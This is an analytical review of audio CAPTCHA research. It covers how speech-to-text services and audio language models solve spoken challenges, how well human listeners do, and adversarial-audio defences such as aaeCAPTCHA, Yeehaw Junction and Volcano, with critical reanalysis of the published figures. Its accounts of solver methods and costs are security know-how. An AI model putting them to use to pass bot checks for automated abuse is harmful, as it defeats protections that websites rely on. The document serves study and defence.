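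On 2 January 2021, the researcher Nikolai Tschacher published a simpler demonstration than unCaptcha. He submitted reCAPTCHA's recording to Google's own speech-to-text service and used the transcript as the answer. The Hacker News (2021) quotes his statement that the service returns the right answer "in over 97% of all cases". The statement does not include the number of recordings he tried, so the figure is best read as "nearly always". ITPro's *Researcher breaks Google CAPTCHA using speech-to-text AI* describes the demonstration as a repair, in which Tschacher modified unCaptcha's code after Google's update had stopped it from working. However, Bock and colleagues had by then announced their own version for spoken phrases.

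In 2017, a single Google service passed about 2% of reCAPTCHA's digit challenges. Four years later, a single Google service passed nearly all of its phrase challenges. Both the recogniser and the challenge had changed, and nobody seems to have tested the old recogniser on the phrases or the new one on the digits, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

Some later tests have reported lower accuracy. Oberthür, Steinebach and Battis (2023), in *Audio captcha breaking and consequences for human users*, combined two common speech-to-text methods and reached an accuracy of about 81%, roughly the same as unCaptcha achieved with six services and a list of corrections.

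### A recogniser on the attacker's own computer

Most solvers after 2016 depended on online services, so one possible defence was for those services to recognise CAPTCHA recordings and refuse to transcribe them. Bock and colleagues thought only Google could easily do this, because it had its own library of recordings to compare against. Other companies would struggle to tell a CAPTCHA from any other short clip of speech.

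This defence has no effect on a recogniser that runs on the attacker's own machine. In *Bypassing Audio reCAPTCHA with Automatic Speech Recognition Models* (2025), Aubry, Devoivre and colleagues tested the "tiny" version of Whisper alongside cloud services from Google, Microsoft and Deepgram. *Aura-CAPTCHA* summarises the results as 97% accuracy for Whisper and 99% for the cloud services, at less than one cent per challenge.

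The summary omits the number of recordings and does not specify whether "accuracy" refers to single digits or whole challenges, although a table in the same paper presents the figures as whole-challenge success rates. Even if they are per-digit rates, Whisper would pass most ten-digit challenges, so the scheme is broken either way.

It is also unclear what the recordings contained. *Aura-CAPTCHA* calls the challenges digit-based, and Google's help page describes typing numbers, but Google had switched to phrases by the end of 2018. It may have switched back or may use both.

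reCAPTCHA was not the only target. *Aura-CAPTCHA* also cites a 2017 paper by Solanki, Krishnan and colleagues, who used off-the-shelf recognition to break several deployed schemes. But "off-the-shelf recognition breaks audio CAPTCHAs" is too general a conclusion, because some recordings still defeat these programs. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) presented several models with 131 deliberately difficult listening challenges, including voices coming from different directions. Whisper "tiny" transcribed one of them correctly. The larger "base" version managed six, and an audio model based on GPT-4 did best with nine, or 6.9%.

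So a model that transcribes reCAPTCHA's digits almost perfectly can fail on more than 99% of another set of recordings. The noise in commercial challenges was evidently much easier for it than some other kinds of difficulty. Newer models may have closed part of the gap. *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) tested more recent models with questions about recordings that had overlapping voices or added noise, and found them "surprisingly competent" at following overlapping speech, though worse than on clean recordings. But the paper's abstract puts the same models only modestly above chance, so it is hard to know how much to rely on the finding.

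### Answering from the sound itself

A program has to do more than transcribe speech to solve a rule challenge. The obvious solution is to add a language model, and Ding and colleagues compared two ways of doing it.

One solver works in two stages. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and a text-only language model works out the answer from the transcript. If the task is to count how many times the digit 4 occurs, the recogniser writes down the digits and the language model counts the fours. Because the language model has only the transcript, it can't distinguish between recordings that sound different but have the same transcript. For example, a bird and a dog may both produce an empty transcript. The language model also can't check a doubtful word against the audio, so it will carry a transcription error into its answer unless the rest of the text reveals the mistake.

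An audio language model converts sound into a series of numerical vectors without first transcribing it, then processes them together with the instruction, much as an ordinary language model processes the words of a question. The loudness, pitch or source of a sound can therefore affect the answer even if nobody speaks. The same model can transcribe the words in a recording or count the birds, depending on the instruction. Bao and colleagues describe such models as general-purpose solvers for this reason.

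That flexibility doesn't guarantee better answers. A single model now has to both recognise speech and handle text, and it may be worse at the first than a specialised recogniser and worse at the second than a large text model.

Ding and colleagues collected 30 recordings from each of seven schemes. They tested three audio language models, Qwen-Audio-Chat, SeaLLMs-Audio-7B and Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, with and without a request to reason step by step. For the two-stage solver, they used two OpenAI recognisers, with and without hints about the task, and passed the transcripts to GPT-4o. The ranges below run from the worst to the best of these settings.

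| Scheme | What the visitor hears or does | Audio language models | Recogniser plus GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geetest | Spoken numbers without noise | 93–100% | 100% |
| Google | Distorted speech in noise | 77–97% | 70–83% |
| MTCaptcha | Spoken numbers over music | 13–47% | 10–17% |
| Telephone-Audio | Telephone-quality speech in noise | 3–10% | 10–30% |
| Math | Solve a spoken arithmetic problem | 0–63% | 13–23% |
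| Character | Count how often one digit occurs | 17–87% | 93–97% |
| Arkose Labs | Identify and classify sounds | 3–47% | 23–30% |

With 30 recordings, a single answer changes a result by more than three percentage points. A solver that passes 29 has a true success rate between about 83% and almost 100%, and one that passes nine could have a rate from 15% to 49%. A solver that passes none could still have a true rate of about 10%. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the large ones are informative.

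Geetest's result was predictable because its recordings contained no noise. Google's recordings did contain noise, but the best audio language model still passed 29 out of 30. The two-stage solver's best result on Google was 25 out of 30 (83%), well below the 97% and 99% that *Aura-CAPTCHA* reports for other recognisers. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The studies may have used different kinds of recordings or scored the answers differently.

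MTCaptcha, which uses music as background noise, resisted the solvers much better. Bursztein and colleagues had found music to be the most resistant noise in their 2011 experiments with artificial challenges, and it still causes trouble even though solvers have changed completely since then. Telephone-Audio was even harder to solve, and human listeners struggled with it too.

A transcript helps with the counting task because counting one digit is trivial for GPT-4o once a recogniser has transcribed the sequence. The two-stage solver had a pass rate of at least 93% in every setting. Among the audio language models, Qwen2-Audio reached 87%, and the other two never exceeded 27%. They may have recognised the digits but miscounted them, or missed some of the digits.

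On math CAPTCHAs, by contrast, Qwen-Audio-Chat did better than the two-stage solver. It passed 63% when asked to reason in steps, up from 23% without that request, while the two-stage solver never passed more than 23%. GPT-4o can certainly add small numbers, so the recogniser presumably lost information during transcription. The other two audio language models passed at most 10%, so the result is better evidence about Qwen-Audio-Chat than about audio language models in general.

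A transcript should be least useful for Arkose Labs, where the visitor has to classify sounds. The two-stage solver still passed 23% to 30% of the time. However, Ding and colleagues mention that visitors choose from a set of options, and if there are only three or four, random guessing would do about as well. Qwen-Audio-Chat's 47% is better evidence that a program can do the task.

Ding and colleagues conclude more than these numbers support when they write that all seven schemes show high machine success rates and that advanced models can easily bypass existing designs. Across all schemes and settings, audio language models averaged 41.67% and the two-stage solver 49.99%, but most of that success came from Geetest, Google and the counting task. On the other four schemes, the averages were only about 17% and 19%, respectively. By the standard Bock and colleagues used, a success rate above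 50%, none of MTCaptcha, Telephone-Audio and Arkose Labs would count as broken.

Still, an attacker would use the best setting for each scheme rather than the average one. Telephone-Audio had the lowest best-solver pass rate in the table, at 30%, and at that rate a program needs between three and four attempts per success on average. Every scheme fails the 1% standard of Bursztein and colleagues and the 5% standard of Tam and colleagues by a wide margin. "Easily" is an exaggeration for four of the seven schemes, but a website that relied on any of the seven without limiting the number of attempts would be vulnerable to bots.

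The results probably also understate what audio language models can do at the end of 2026. The models tested were small and fairly old even when the paper appeared in January. Two of them have about seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the Qwen models date from 2023 and 2024. In November, Bao and colleagues tested seven audio language models, including the newer gpt-realtime-2 and qwen3.5-omni-plus, on 100 challenges from each of nine earlier schemes. The strongest attack on each scheme passed between 45% and 100% of the challenges. The two studies share only the Math and Character designs, so the higher minimum doesn't by itself measure progress. It does show that the newer models can solve a wide range of designs.

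One of those nine schemes shows how little labelled data a solver now needs. Its recordings mix real words with speech-like nonsense, and the listener has to report only the real words. The best model passed 27% of the challenges without any help. With one worked example and no further training, the best result was 62%. In 2014, Darnstädt and colleagues needed at least 200 labelled words for reCAPTCHA.

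## The view that no distorted recording can be both usable and secure

By 2011 there was a simple explanation for these failures. As a designer adds noise, people fail the test before programs do. Bursztein and colleagues came to suspect this after seeing how little most noise affected their solver, and wrote that it might be impossible, with the methods of the time, to make secure audio CAPTCHAs that people can use.

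In Marketplace's *Why blind internet users are angry with Google, CAPTCHA* (2013), the researcher Jeffrey Bigham describes designers as looking for a "sweet spot" where people can follow a recording and programs can't. If the explanation is right, no such spot exists. Bigham had tested several audio CAPTCHAs and thought the ones people found easier were "probably the ones that were most easy for computer programs to solve".

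### Two curves

The argument is easiest to follow as a graph of success rate against the amount of distortion, *d*. One curve, *H*(*d*), is for humans and the other, *M*(*d*), is for machines. Both start near 100% for clear speech and fall as distortion increases. A website needs a level of distortion where *H* is high and *M* is low. *jCaptcha Accessible human validation* (Davidson, 2014) gives the same targets as Chellapilla and colleagues, about 90% for people and 0.01% for programs. Bursztein and colleagues use a more lenient standard of 1% for programs.

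Let *a* be the most distortion people can take before their success rate drops below 90%, and *b* the least distortion that pushes programs down to 1%. Since both curves only go down, a usable setting exists if and only if

*b* ≤ *a*.

An audio CAPTCHA can be insecure even if people do better on it than programs. If people pass 80% of the time and programs 47%, a program still gets through on almost half its attempts.

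For a ten-digit challenge that forgives no mistakes, a 90% success rate requires people to identify each digit with probability 0.9^(1/10), or about 99%. To keep a program at 1%, its per-digit accuracy can't exceed 0.01^(1/10), or about 63%. The noise must therefore make the program miss digits about 35 times as often as people do. That was less far-fetched around 2000 than it looks now, because Lippmann had often found a ratio above ten even on clear speech. (The calculation assumes independent errors. Clustered errors would ease the demand on people and tighten the one on programs.)

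Programs also get better at recognizing digits in noise from one decade to the next, but people don't. So *b* keeps moving to the right while *a* stays where it is, and once the gap has closed for one kind of noise, it stays closed.

The 2011 experiments with artificial noise measured well how the solver's accuracy changed with noise, but Bursztein and colleagues report no human results for those recordings. They had trouble getting reliable labels for commercial challenges and inferred from this that human accuracy "plummets", so the argument's claim about people began as an educated guess.

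### How well people do

Human listeners did poorly on audio CAPTCHAs when tested. Bigham and Cavender (2009), in *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use*, tested ten kinds from major websites on 89 blind and 73 sighted people. Blind participants passed 43% on the first try and sighted participants 39%. Second and third attempts rarely helped. The sighted participants passed nearly 80% of visual CAPTCHAs.

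Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues (2010), in *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, ran a much larger test on Mechanical Turk, with three workers for each recording. They estimated the human success rate at 52% across eight audio schemes, compared with 87% for images. Even these figures are generous, because the researchers had no answer key and treated the most common answer as correct. When all three workers gave different answers, they assumed that one was right.

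This method can't produce a success rate below 33%. Google's challenge scored 35%, but the three workers gave three different answers on 95% of its recordings, so they may have gotten almost none right. A visitor who fails has to try a new recording, so a challenge with a success rate of *q* that takes *t* seconds per attempt takes *t*/*q* seconds to pass on average. For Google's, that was 100 seconds at the 35% rate, and it would be longer if the true rate was lower.

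The same paper reports that all three workers agreed on 31% of the audio recordings, but this conflicts with its other numbers. The figures for the eight schemes average about 15%, and only that average is consistent with an overall success rate of 52%.

Some of these failures had causes other than noise. The workers were not told whether to expect letters, digits or words. Language seems to have mattered less, since native English speakers did at most eight percentage points better than the others on any scheme.

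The web page was a bigger obstacle. A blind visitor had to press play and then move to the answer box with a screen reader, which talked over the recording. Bigham and Cavender put the play and rewind controls into the answer box, so that listeners could pause, type and go back without leaving it. With the same recordings, blind participants' first-try success rate rose from 43% to 68.5%. The early studies had therefore underestimated how well people can understand the recordings, although the improved rate was still far below 90%.

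Memory is another cause. In *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Usable and Secure Audio reCAPTCHA* (2019), Jain, Tripathi and colleagues report a 2017 test of Google's ten-digit challenge on 60 sighted and 19 visually impaired people. The sighted participants passed 89% of the challenges and the visually impaired participants 27%. The sighted participants had written the digits down, while the others had to remember all ten and then say them aloud. The groups differed in other ways too, since most of the sighted participants were American and all the visually impaired ones were Indian. A visitor who can type each digit as it plays has less to remember, so 27% probably understates how well blind people do in ordinary use.

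Jain and colleagues suspect that having to remember the words also made an earlier design harder to pass. That design used clips from old radio programmes, an idea Tam and colleagues proposed in 2008. Ten blind participants, who had to remember and type six to ten words per challenge, passed 46% of the challenges.

### People and programs on the same schemes

Low human success rates support the argument only if programs do well on the same recordings. The six schemes that Bursztein and colleagues attacked in 2011 were also in the 2010 study of human listeners. In this table, the human figures are upper limits for exact answers, and the solver's figures cover all challenges, including those it cut up wrongly.

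| Scheme | Human success rate, at most | Machine success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize.net | 59% | 89% |
| eBay | 63% | 71% |
| Digg | 38% | 41% |
| Microsoft | 38% | 39% |
| Yahoo | 68% | 45% |
| reCAPTCHA | 47% | 1.5% |

The solver did at least as well as people on four of the six schemes. Only reCAPTCHA came close to the 1% target for programs, but fewer than half of its human listeners passed, so no scheme came near the targets for both programs and people.

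The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, though. For Authorize.net, eBay and Digg, the solver was tested only on recordings that three workers had agreed on, which were probably easier than average. On Digg, three workers agreed on only 1% of recordings, so the solver's 41% may not hold for the other 99%. The comparison is most reliable for eBay, because Bursztein and Bethard's solver solved 75% of its recordings in 2009, in a test that wasn't limited to recordings three people had agreed on.

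Hendrik Meutzner, Dorothea Kolossa and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum examined the trade-off in a 2014 paper on attacking audio CAPTCHAs with speech recognition. The university's *Distinguishing man and machine on the Internet* (2016) reports that in Meutzner's tests, people passed 24% of the challenges from a large search engine, while a program passed 63%. At those rates, a visitor who failed was more likely to be a person than one who passed. The search engine was presumably Google, since *Toward Improved Audio CAPTCHAs Based on Auditory Perception and Language Understanding* (Meutzner, Gupta and colleagues, 2016) uses reCAPTCHA as its baseline.

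Sighted participants who took notes solved 89% of the challenges in Google's 2017 version, slightly more than the 85% that unCaptcha solved that year. But audio CAPTCHAs exist mainly for people who can't see, and visually impaired participants scored 58 points lower than unCaptcha.

In the most recent comparison, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested people and programs on the same seven schemes. Of the 63 participants, 36 were visually impaired. Each participant listened to 12 recordings, and at least three people heard each recording.

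Ding and colleagues' scoring method understates how well people did. For each recording, they kept only the result of the listener who needed the most attempts, so a recording counts as solved on the first attempt only if every listener got it right the first time. They nevertheless describe the resulting figures as the percentage of people who succeeded.

If all three listeners passed a share *s* of the recordings on the first attempt, their average first-attempt success rate was between *s* and (2 + *s*)/3. The lower limit assumes that all three failed on every other recording, and the upper limit assumes that only one did. For Google, *s* was 23%, so the average rate was between 23% and 74%. If the listeners' mistakes were unrelated, it would be the cube root of 0.23, or about 61%.

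| Scheme | All listeners right first time | Range for individual listeners | Best solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geetest | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 23% | 23–74% | 97% |
| Telephone-Audio | 23% | 23–74% | 30% |
| MTCaptcha | 80% | 80–93% | 47% |
| Math | 80% | 80–93% | 63% |
| Arkose Labs | 77% | 77–92% | 47% |
| Character | 50% | 50–83% | 97% |

The average for the seven schemes is 62% by the paper's method, but it could be as high as 87% for individual listeners. With only 30 recordings per scheme, sampling error adds several points of uncertainty to these ranges. The paper doesn't give separate results for visually impaired participants.

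The difference between Geetest and Google is the best evidence in the trial for the two-curve argument. People and the best solvers all passed Geetest's clean recordings. On Google's distorted ones, people scored at least 26 points lower and the best solver three points lower, so the distortion mostly kept out people. The two schemes differ in more than their noise, but it's hard to see what else would lower people's scores so much and the solver's so little.

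MTCaptcha, which plays music behind spoken numbers, fits this view less well, because people beat the best solver by at least 33 percentage points. But a website still can't use that gap to block solvers without also blocking many people. If it required six correct answers in a row, a solver that passes 47% of challenges would succeed only about 1% of the time. But a person who passes 93% of them would get through all six only 66% of the time, and one who passes 80% only 26% of the time.

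Telephone-Audio could go either way. Its best solver passed 30%, which is within the range for people.

### Noise set to the recogniser's limit

The strongest evidence against the argument comes from Jain and colleagues, who built a program that sets the noise separately for each recording. It takes a short clip from an old radio show, podcast or lecture and picks a word that speech recognisers can identify. Then it searches for the least noise at which both IBM's and Google's recognisers miss that word. On the graph, the program stops at *b* for each recording, so people never hear more noise than is needed to defeat those two recognisers. If the recognisers still succeed at the maximum noise level, the program discards the clip.

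In the best version, people heard five to seven words and repeated the last two. Sighted participants passed 78% of the tests on the first attempt, and visually impaired participants passed 81%. The researchers also tried recognisers from Microsoft and Amazon, which had not been used to set the noise. Neither transcribed a single clip correctly. After noise-removal software cleaned the recordings, the success rate was 0.7%.

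The argument rules out a gap like this between human and machine success rates. The machine success rate is below the 1% standard. The human success rate is short of 90%, but it is much higher than on most deployed schemes, and it rose above 85% with a second attempt.

The 0.7% is in some doubt because the paper counts clips that a recogniser "correctly transcribed" without specifying whether it had to get both of the clip's words right. A visitor only has to get one of them right, give or take a letter. The other is a word that IBM's recogniser was unsure of before the program added any noise, and the program includes it so that visitors' answers can help to transcribe it. If a recogniser had to get the whole clip right, the test was much harder for programs than the real challenge would be.

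The human results also came from favourable conditions. The program filtered out short words and clips in which the speaker changed, participants could skip recordings without penalty, and they answered by voice.

One comparison does suggest that people had a real advantage. The researchers also tested a version with only the two words and nothing before them. The longer clips needed more noise because the earlier words helped the recognisers too, but people still did better on them, by four points in the sighted group and six in the visually impaired group.

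The bigger problem is that the noise was set for the recognisers of 2017. Jain and colleagues point out that a designer can add newer recognisers to the program, which will then raise the noise until those fail as well. But people's success rate was already below the target, at about 80%, and every increase in noise lowers it further. The two-curve argument predicts this. The study shows that *b* was not far from *a* in 2017, and *b* has moved since then.

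### More than one kind of distortion

The graph has a single axis for distortion, but a sound can be distorted in many ways, each with its own pair of curves. Even if no amount of hiss now stops machines without also stopping people, another kind of distortion may still do so.

The results above show that no single quantity sets the difficulty for both people and programs. Google's challenge was harder than MTCaptcha's for people but much easier for the best solver. In the 2011 experiments, too, echoes hardly affected the solver, while music at the same volume lowered its success rate a good deal.

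Meutzner, Gupta and colleagues blame severe distortion for the low human success rates, but argue that a design could achieve a better trade-off by using something people's hearing does well. Ruhr-Universität Bochum gives the example that people listening with both ears can tell apart up to five sounds at once, partly because each sound reaches one ear slightly earlier and louder than the other. Adding hiss makes no use of this ability. One of Meutzner's designs, which mixes real words with gibberish, had a human success rate of 60% and a machine success rate of 14%.

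Programs have since got better at this kind of challenge. Given one worked example, the best audio language model that Bao and colleagues tested passed 62%. This may be a sign that every gap closes eventually, as a defender of the two-curve argument could claim, but that would be a prediction about machine hearing in general. If programs come to hear as well as people under every possible change to a sound, undistorted listening tests will fail too, so the trade-off between noise and usability won't be what makes these tests fail.

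Published tests cover only a small fraction of the possible distortions. Kochanski and colleagues analysed 18 sets of distortions in 2002, Bursztein and colleagues used ten kinds of noise in 2011, and websites have mostly used the same kinds of hiss, chatter, echo and music. Almost all of these are everyday sounds that make speech harder to follow for both people and machines.

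## The view that the distortion was aimed at the wrong listener

Hadi Abdullah and colleagues give a second explanation in *Attacks as Defenses*. They write that audio CAPTCHAs are so easy to break because of "a fundamental misunderstanding of their adversary". Designers added everyday noise that made the whole recording worse, with no particular reason to expect it to hinder programs more than people. They could have changed only what a speech recogniser depends on and a person doesn't.

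This is possible because software and ears process sound differently. Many recognisers convert sound into numbers using a method that only roughly imitates human hearing. Slides on the same work from the Florida Institute for Cybersecurity Research (2024) list some features of hearing that the method leaves out, such as the fact that people don't notice very faint frequencies and can follow one voice at a crowded party. A change that people barely notice can therefore greatly alter the recogniser's numbers.

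Researchers first used these differences against voice assistants, for example by hiding a spoken command in a piece of music. Adversarial audio is sound altered by calculation to mislead a recogniser while people can still understand it. Abdullah and colleagues proposed using it as a defence, where the website alters the sound to mislead the solver's recogniser. If that works, audio CAPTCHAs failed because designers chose the wrong distortions, and better distortions could fix them.

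### A small change in the most damaging direction

Hossen and Hei (2022), in *aaeCAPTCHA*, borrow the mathematics of training. When developers train a recogniser, a program calculates a number called the loss, which is large when the transcript is far from the right one, and adjusts the recogniser to make the loss smaller. Hossen and Hei leave the recogniser alone and adjust the sound to make the loss larger. For a recording *x* with correct transcript *y*, they look for the change *δ* that

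maximises *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*.

Here *f* is the recogniser, *L* is the loss, and *δᵢ* is the change to one of the 16,000 measurements in each second of sound. The program works out whether raising or lowering each measurement would increase the loss, moves each one a small step in that direction, cuts any change larger than *ε* back to *ε*, and repeats this 50 times. The limit *ε* was about 1% of the largest value a measurement can take, and the speech had almost 40 times as much energy as the change.

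Random noise of the same size should do much less. Suppose that moving any one of *n* measurements by *ε* changes the loss by about *g*. Random changes raise the loss in some places and lower it in others, so their total effect is typically around *g*√*n*. The calculated changes all push the same way, for a total of *gn*. For one second of sound, that is about 126 times as much. (This is a rough estimate, because the effects stop adding up neatly as the change grows.)

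Hossen and Hei fitted the change to DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, on 500 audiobook sentences of six to twelve words. They then tested other open-source models and three commercial services. A solver had to get every word right.

| Recogniser | Success rate, unaltered | Success rate, altered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech (the target) | 66.0% | 0% |
| DeepSpeech 2 | 68.6% | 0.4% |
| Wave2Letter+ | 71.4% | 0.4% |
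| Lingvo | 82.2% | 0.4% |
| Kaldi | 59.2% | 0.4% |
| Jasper | 84.4% | 4.4% |
| IBM | 63.8% | 5.6% |
| Wit.ai | 68.0% | 12.2% |
| Google | 61.6% | 17.6% |

They also tested 100 workers on Mechanical Turk, who passed 85% of the unaltered recordings and 74% of the altered ones. The distortion lowered people's success rate by 11 percentage points and every recogniser's by at least 44. This is good evidence that a well-chosen distortion can hinder machines far more than people.

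It is weaker evidence that the scheme is secure. A distortion "transfers" if it also misleads recognisers other than its target. This one transferred almost completely to the open-source models, perhaps because they were trained on the same audiobooks as DeepSpeech. The commercial services were not trained on those audiobooks, and Google's passed 17.6% of the challenges, well above the 1% and 5% standards. Hossen and Hei argue that fees would make these services unprofitable for attackers, but *Aura-CAPTCHA* puts the cost at less than one cent per challenge.

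An attacker can also train on altered recordings. When Hossen and Hei did this, Jasper's success rate rose to 34.8%, and four other models reached between 13% and 21%. Fitting the alterations to the retrained DeepSpeech brought Jasper back down to about 15% and the others below 7%. A website would have to refit the alterations each time attackers retrained their models, which Hossen and Hei doubt is practical.

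### Removing what people don't need

Abdullah and colleagues rejected this kind of change for CAPTCHAs because they wanted the recogniser to return nothing. In their tests, audio fitted to DeepSpeech often made another recogniser return a transcript that was wrong but still sounded like the right answer. An attacker could turn "Juan too tree" back into "one two three" with a list of sound-alikes like the one Bock and colleagues used.

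They began with an earlier method, Kenansville, which splits a sound into its frequencies and deletes the quietest ones. People don't miss these frequencies, but natural recordings never have completely empty frequencies, so recognisers haven't been trained on such gaps. However, adding a little hiss fills the gaps again. Without hiss, Kenansville could defeat Google's service on more than 90% of clips before the sound became worse than an old mobile phone call, but with hiss it could defeat it on only about half.

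Their own method, Yeehaw Junction, also flattens the loudest frequencies. The vowel in "hat" has one peak at around 585 Hz and another at around 1,710 Hz, and people recognise the vowel mainly by where the peaks are. The height of the peaks affects how loud it sounds. If |*X*(*f*)| is the strength of the sound at frequency *f*, the new strength is

min(|*X*(*f*)|, *c*) if |*X*(*f*)| ≥ *q*, and 0 otherwise,

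where *q* is the limit for quiet frequencies and *c* is the cap for loud ones. The program searches for the mildest cap at which a chosen recogniser returns an empty transcript. It adds hiss before each test, so hiss alone shouldn't undo the result.

The security test used 560 clips, each with a single word, digit or letter. This table shows how often each service still returned some text, right or wrong.

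| Clips fitted to | Azure | Google | IBM | Wit.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 0% | 7% | 3% | 19% |
| Google | 46% | 0% | 4% | 24% |
| IBM | 69% | 18% | 0% | 36% |
| Wit.ai | 57% | 24% | 3% | 0% |

The paper's headline machine success rate, 0.004%, comes from the first row. Wit.ai returned something for 19% of the clips fitted to Azure, and 0.19^6 is about 0.005%, so the published figure seems to be rounded down. Nobody measured this rate on whole challenges, and it assumes the six results are independent. But it counts every reply as correct, which favours the attacker. Even if the four services never replied to the same clip, an attacker using all of them would get a reply for at most 29% of clips, and 0.29^6 is only 0.06%.

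A solver trained on the altered sound did better. Abdullah and colleagues trained small networks on the method's output, using 72,800 clips. The best one identified 51% of single items, so it would solve a six-item challenge about 1.8% of the time (0.51^6). They conclude that such training can't break the scheme, yet they also adopt the 1% standard, which this solver exceeds. Deleting more frequencies would lower the rate to about 0.5% but would also reduce sound quality. The design they started from was only 85% accurate on clean clips, so a more capable one might do better.

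For the human test, 201 people each transcribed one phrase of three or four words from Yeehaw Junction, one from reCAPTCHA and one from a version of Kenansville strengthened against hiss. They made an average of 1.21 word errors on Yeehaw Junction, 1.50 on reCAPTCHA and 3.09 on Kenansville. The paper gives no human success rate, but the figures put limits on it. If the number of errors has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the share of answers with at least one error is at least

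*μ*² / (*μ*² + *σ*²).

For Yeehaw Junction, *σ* was 1.69, so at most 66% of the answers were fully correct. If nobody made more than four errors, at least 57% were. For reCAPTCHA, at most 50% of the answers were fully correct. Yeehaw Junction was therefore probably the easier of the two, but its success rate was well below the usual 90% target. The researchers used only four recordings from each scheme, and a different four might have reversed that ranking.

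### Digits for people and digits for machines

*AdvCAPTCHA* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2024) compared three designs against ordinary background noise, using challenges of six spoken digits. One design, Kenan, is based on Kenansville and deletes quiet frequencies. Another, Devil, replaces everyday noise with a faint calculated background. To make that background, the researchers trained a model to imitate a commercial recogniser, tuned the noise to fool the imitation, and made it louder until the real service failed too.

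Volcano combines digits meant for people with digits meant for machines. A program makes the first kind by deleting frequencies from a digit until the recogniser returns nothing. It makes the second kind by turning down a clean digit until people can hardly hear it but the recogniser still identifies it. A person might hear the combined recording as a 3, while a recogniser returns a 5.

The researchers tested the designs in May 2021 on services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Wit.ai, and on a vote among them. They also trained their own recognisers, with and without examples of the altered digits. The machine success rates are estimates based on per-digit accuracy. The human results come from 121 sighted people.

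| Design | Digits needed | Human success rate | Vote among services | Best self-trained recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 6 of 6 | 90% | 70.10% | 0.15% |
| Kenan | 5 of 6 | 90% | 31.91% | 5.1% |
| Devil | 5 of 6 | 95% | 92.51% | 0.13% |
| Devil | 6 of 6 | 79% | 61.19% | under 0.01% |
| Volcano | 3 of 6 | 90% | 0.22% | 5.6% |

The study presents 61.19% for Devil as an improvement on 70.10%, but people also did worse on Devil. The gap between people and the vote was 18 percentage points for Devil and 20 for ordinary noise, so Devil was no better at distinguishing people from the vote.

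Kenan did better. If all six digits had to be correct, people would pass 60% of its challenges and the vote would pass about 8%. But people passed 90% of the challenges with ordinary noise, even though Kenan changed the sound much less by physical measures. The frequencies Kenan removed evidently mattered to people too.

Random guessing would do better than the 0.22% recorded for Volcano, the lowest success rate in the table. A guess gets each digit right 10% of the time, so the chance of getting at least three of the six right, which is enough to pass, is 1.6%. The vote fell below this because the faint digits led it to wrong answers. An attacker could therefore beat the 1% standard without using the recording. People also need the lenient pass mark, because they got all six digits right on only 25% of the challenges.

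The website can also treat a visitor as a program if a failed answer contains at least four of the faint digits. This would catch the vote 99% of the time, while flagging about 5% of human attempts. Azure, which recognised more of the faint digits than most services, would be caught 63% of the time, and Wit.ai only 1%. So for some solvers, more sensitive recognition would be a disadvantage. But this method depends on the solver reporting every digit it can detect.

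Eleven visually impaired people also took part and passed more than 90% of the challenges in every design. Eight of them liked Volcano least, and several complained of sudden high-pitched peaks.

### A recogniser chosen afterwards

The main objection to all these schemes concerns the order of events. Someone attacking a voice assistant knows which recogniser to fool. A website has to release its recording first, and the attacker can then choose any recogniser. The machine success rate that matters for a change *δ* is therefore

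*M*(*δ*) = max *P*(*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y*),

where the maximum is over every recogniser *f* that an attacker could use, including ones that don't exist yet. The website has to mislead all of them, and the attacker needs only one that still works.

In the Yeehaw Junction table, clips fitted to Azure defeated the other three services most of the time, but Azure returned something for 69% of the clips fitted to IBM. If all those replies were correct, Azure would pass 0.69^6, or 11%, of six-item challenges. Fitting clips to Azure took the strongest flattening, so clips fitted to a hard target usually defeated easier ones too, but clips fitted to an easy target often failed against harder ones. A better future recogniser could have the same advantage over Azure that Azure had over IBM.

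Abdullah and colleagues accept that someone may break their scheme, but they expect the general approach to remain useful. A website can refit its recordings whenever a better recogniser appears. But their clips fitted to Azure already had the worst sound quality of the four sets, so refitting brings back the trade-off between security and usability. Lee and colleagues also warn that their designs may become less effective against newer recognisers, and they call for continued testing.

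### The schemes in 2026

In 2026, Bao and colleagues used audio language models to attack nine earlier schemes, including rebuilt versions of aaeCAPTCHA, Yeehaw Junction and Volcano. The best attack on each scheme passed at least 45% of the challenges. Without extra prompting, worked examples or repeated attempts, the best model still passed at least 27%. Nobody trained the models on the altered sound, and Ding and colleagues also leave attacks that use such training for future work.

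Bao and colleagues also gave 50 people one challenge from each scheme. These are the results next to those of the original studies:

| Scheme | Human success rate, original | Human success rate, 2026 | Highest machine success rate, original | Machine success rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaeCAPTCHA | 74% | 12% | 34.8% | at least 45% |
| Yeehaw Junction | at most 66% | 24% | about 1.8% | at least 45% |
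| Volcano | 90% (25% for all six digits) | 6% | 5.6% | at least 45% |

With 50 answers per scheme, the true rate behind the 12% could be about 6% to 24%, and the true rate behind the 24% could be about 14% to 37%. Chance therefore can't explain most of the decline in the human results.

Different scoring rules explain much of the gap for Volcano. Bao and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so they presumably required all six digits, which makes the comparison 25% against 6%. The stricter rule also makes the machine result more impressive. If errors are independent, a solver that gets all six digits right 45% of the time must identify each digit with a probability of about 0.88, and it would pass nearly every challenge under the original rule of three out of six.

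Scoring doesn't explain the result for aaeCAPTCHA, because Hossen and Hei also required every word to be right. The listeners don't seem to have been careless, since the same 50 people passed 90% of the spoken arithmetic challenges and 96% of the sound-counting ones. They also replayed about 70% of the recordings from the three adversarial schemes.

The pace of the recordings may have played a part. People passed only 18% of the challenges in Control, another of the schemes, which plays letters and digits with ordinary noise. They passed 94% in Pauses, which sets the same task but leaves two seconds between characters. Lee and colleagues had left 1.25 seconds between Volcano's digits. If the rebuilt version left less, people would have had more trouble keeping up. But shorter gaps are unlikely to explain the aaeCAPTCHA result, because the original recordings were also continuous sentences.

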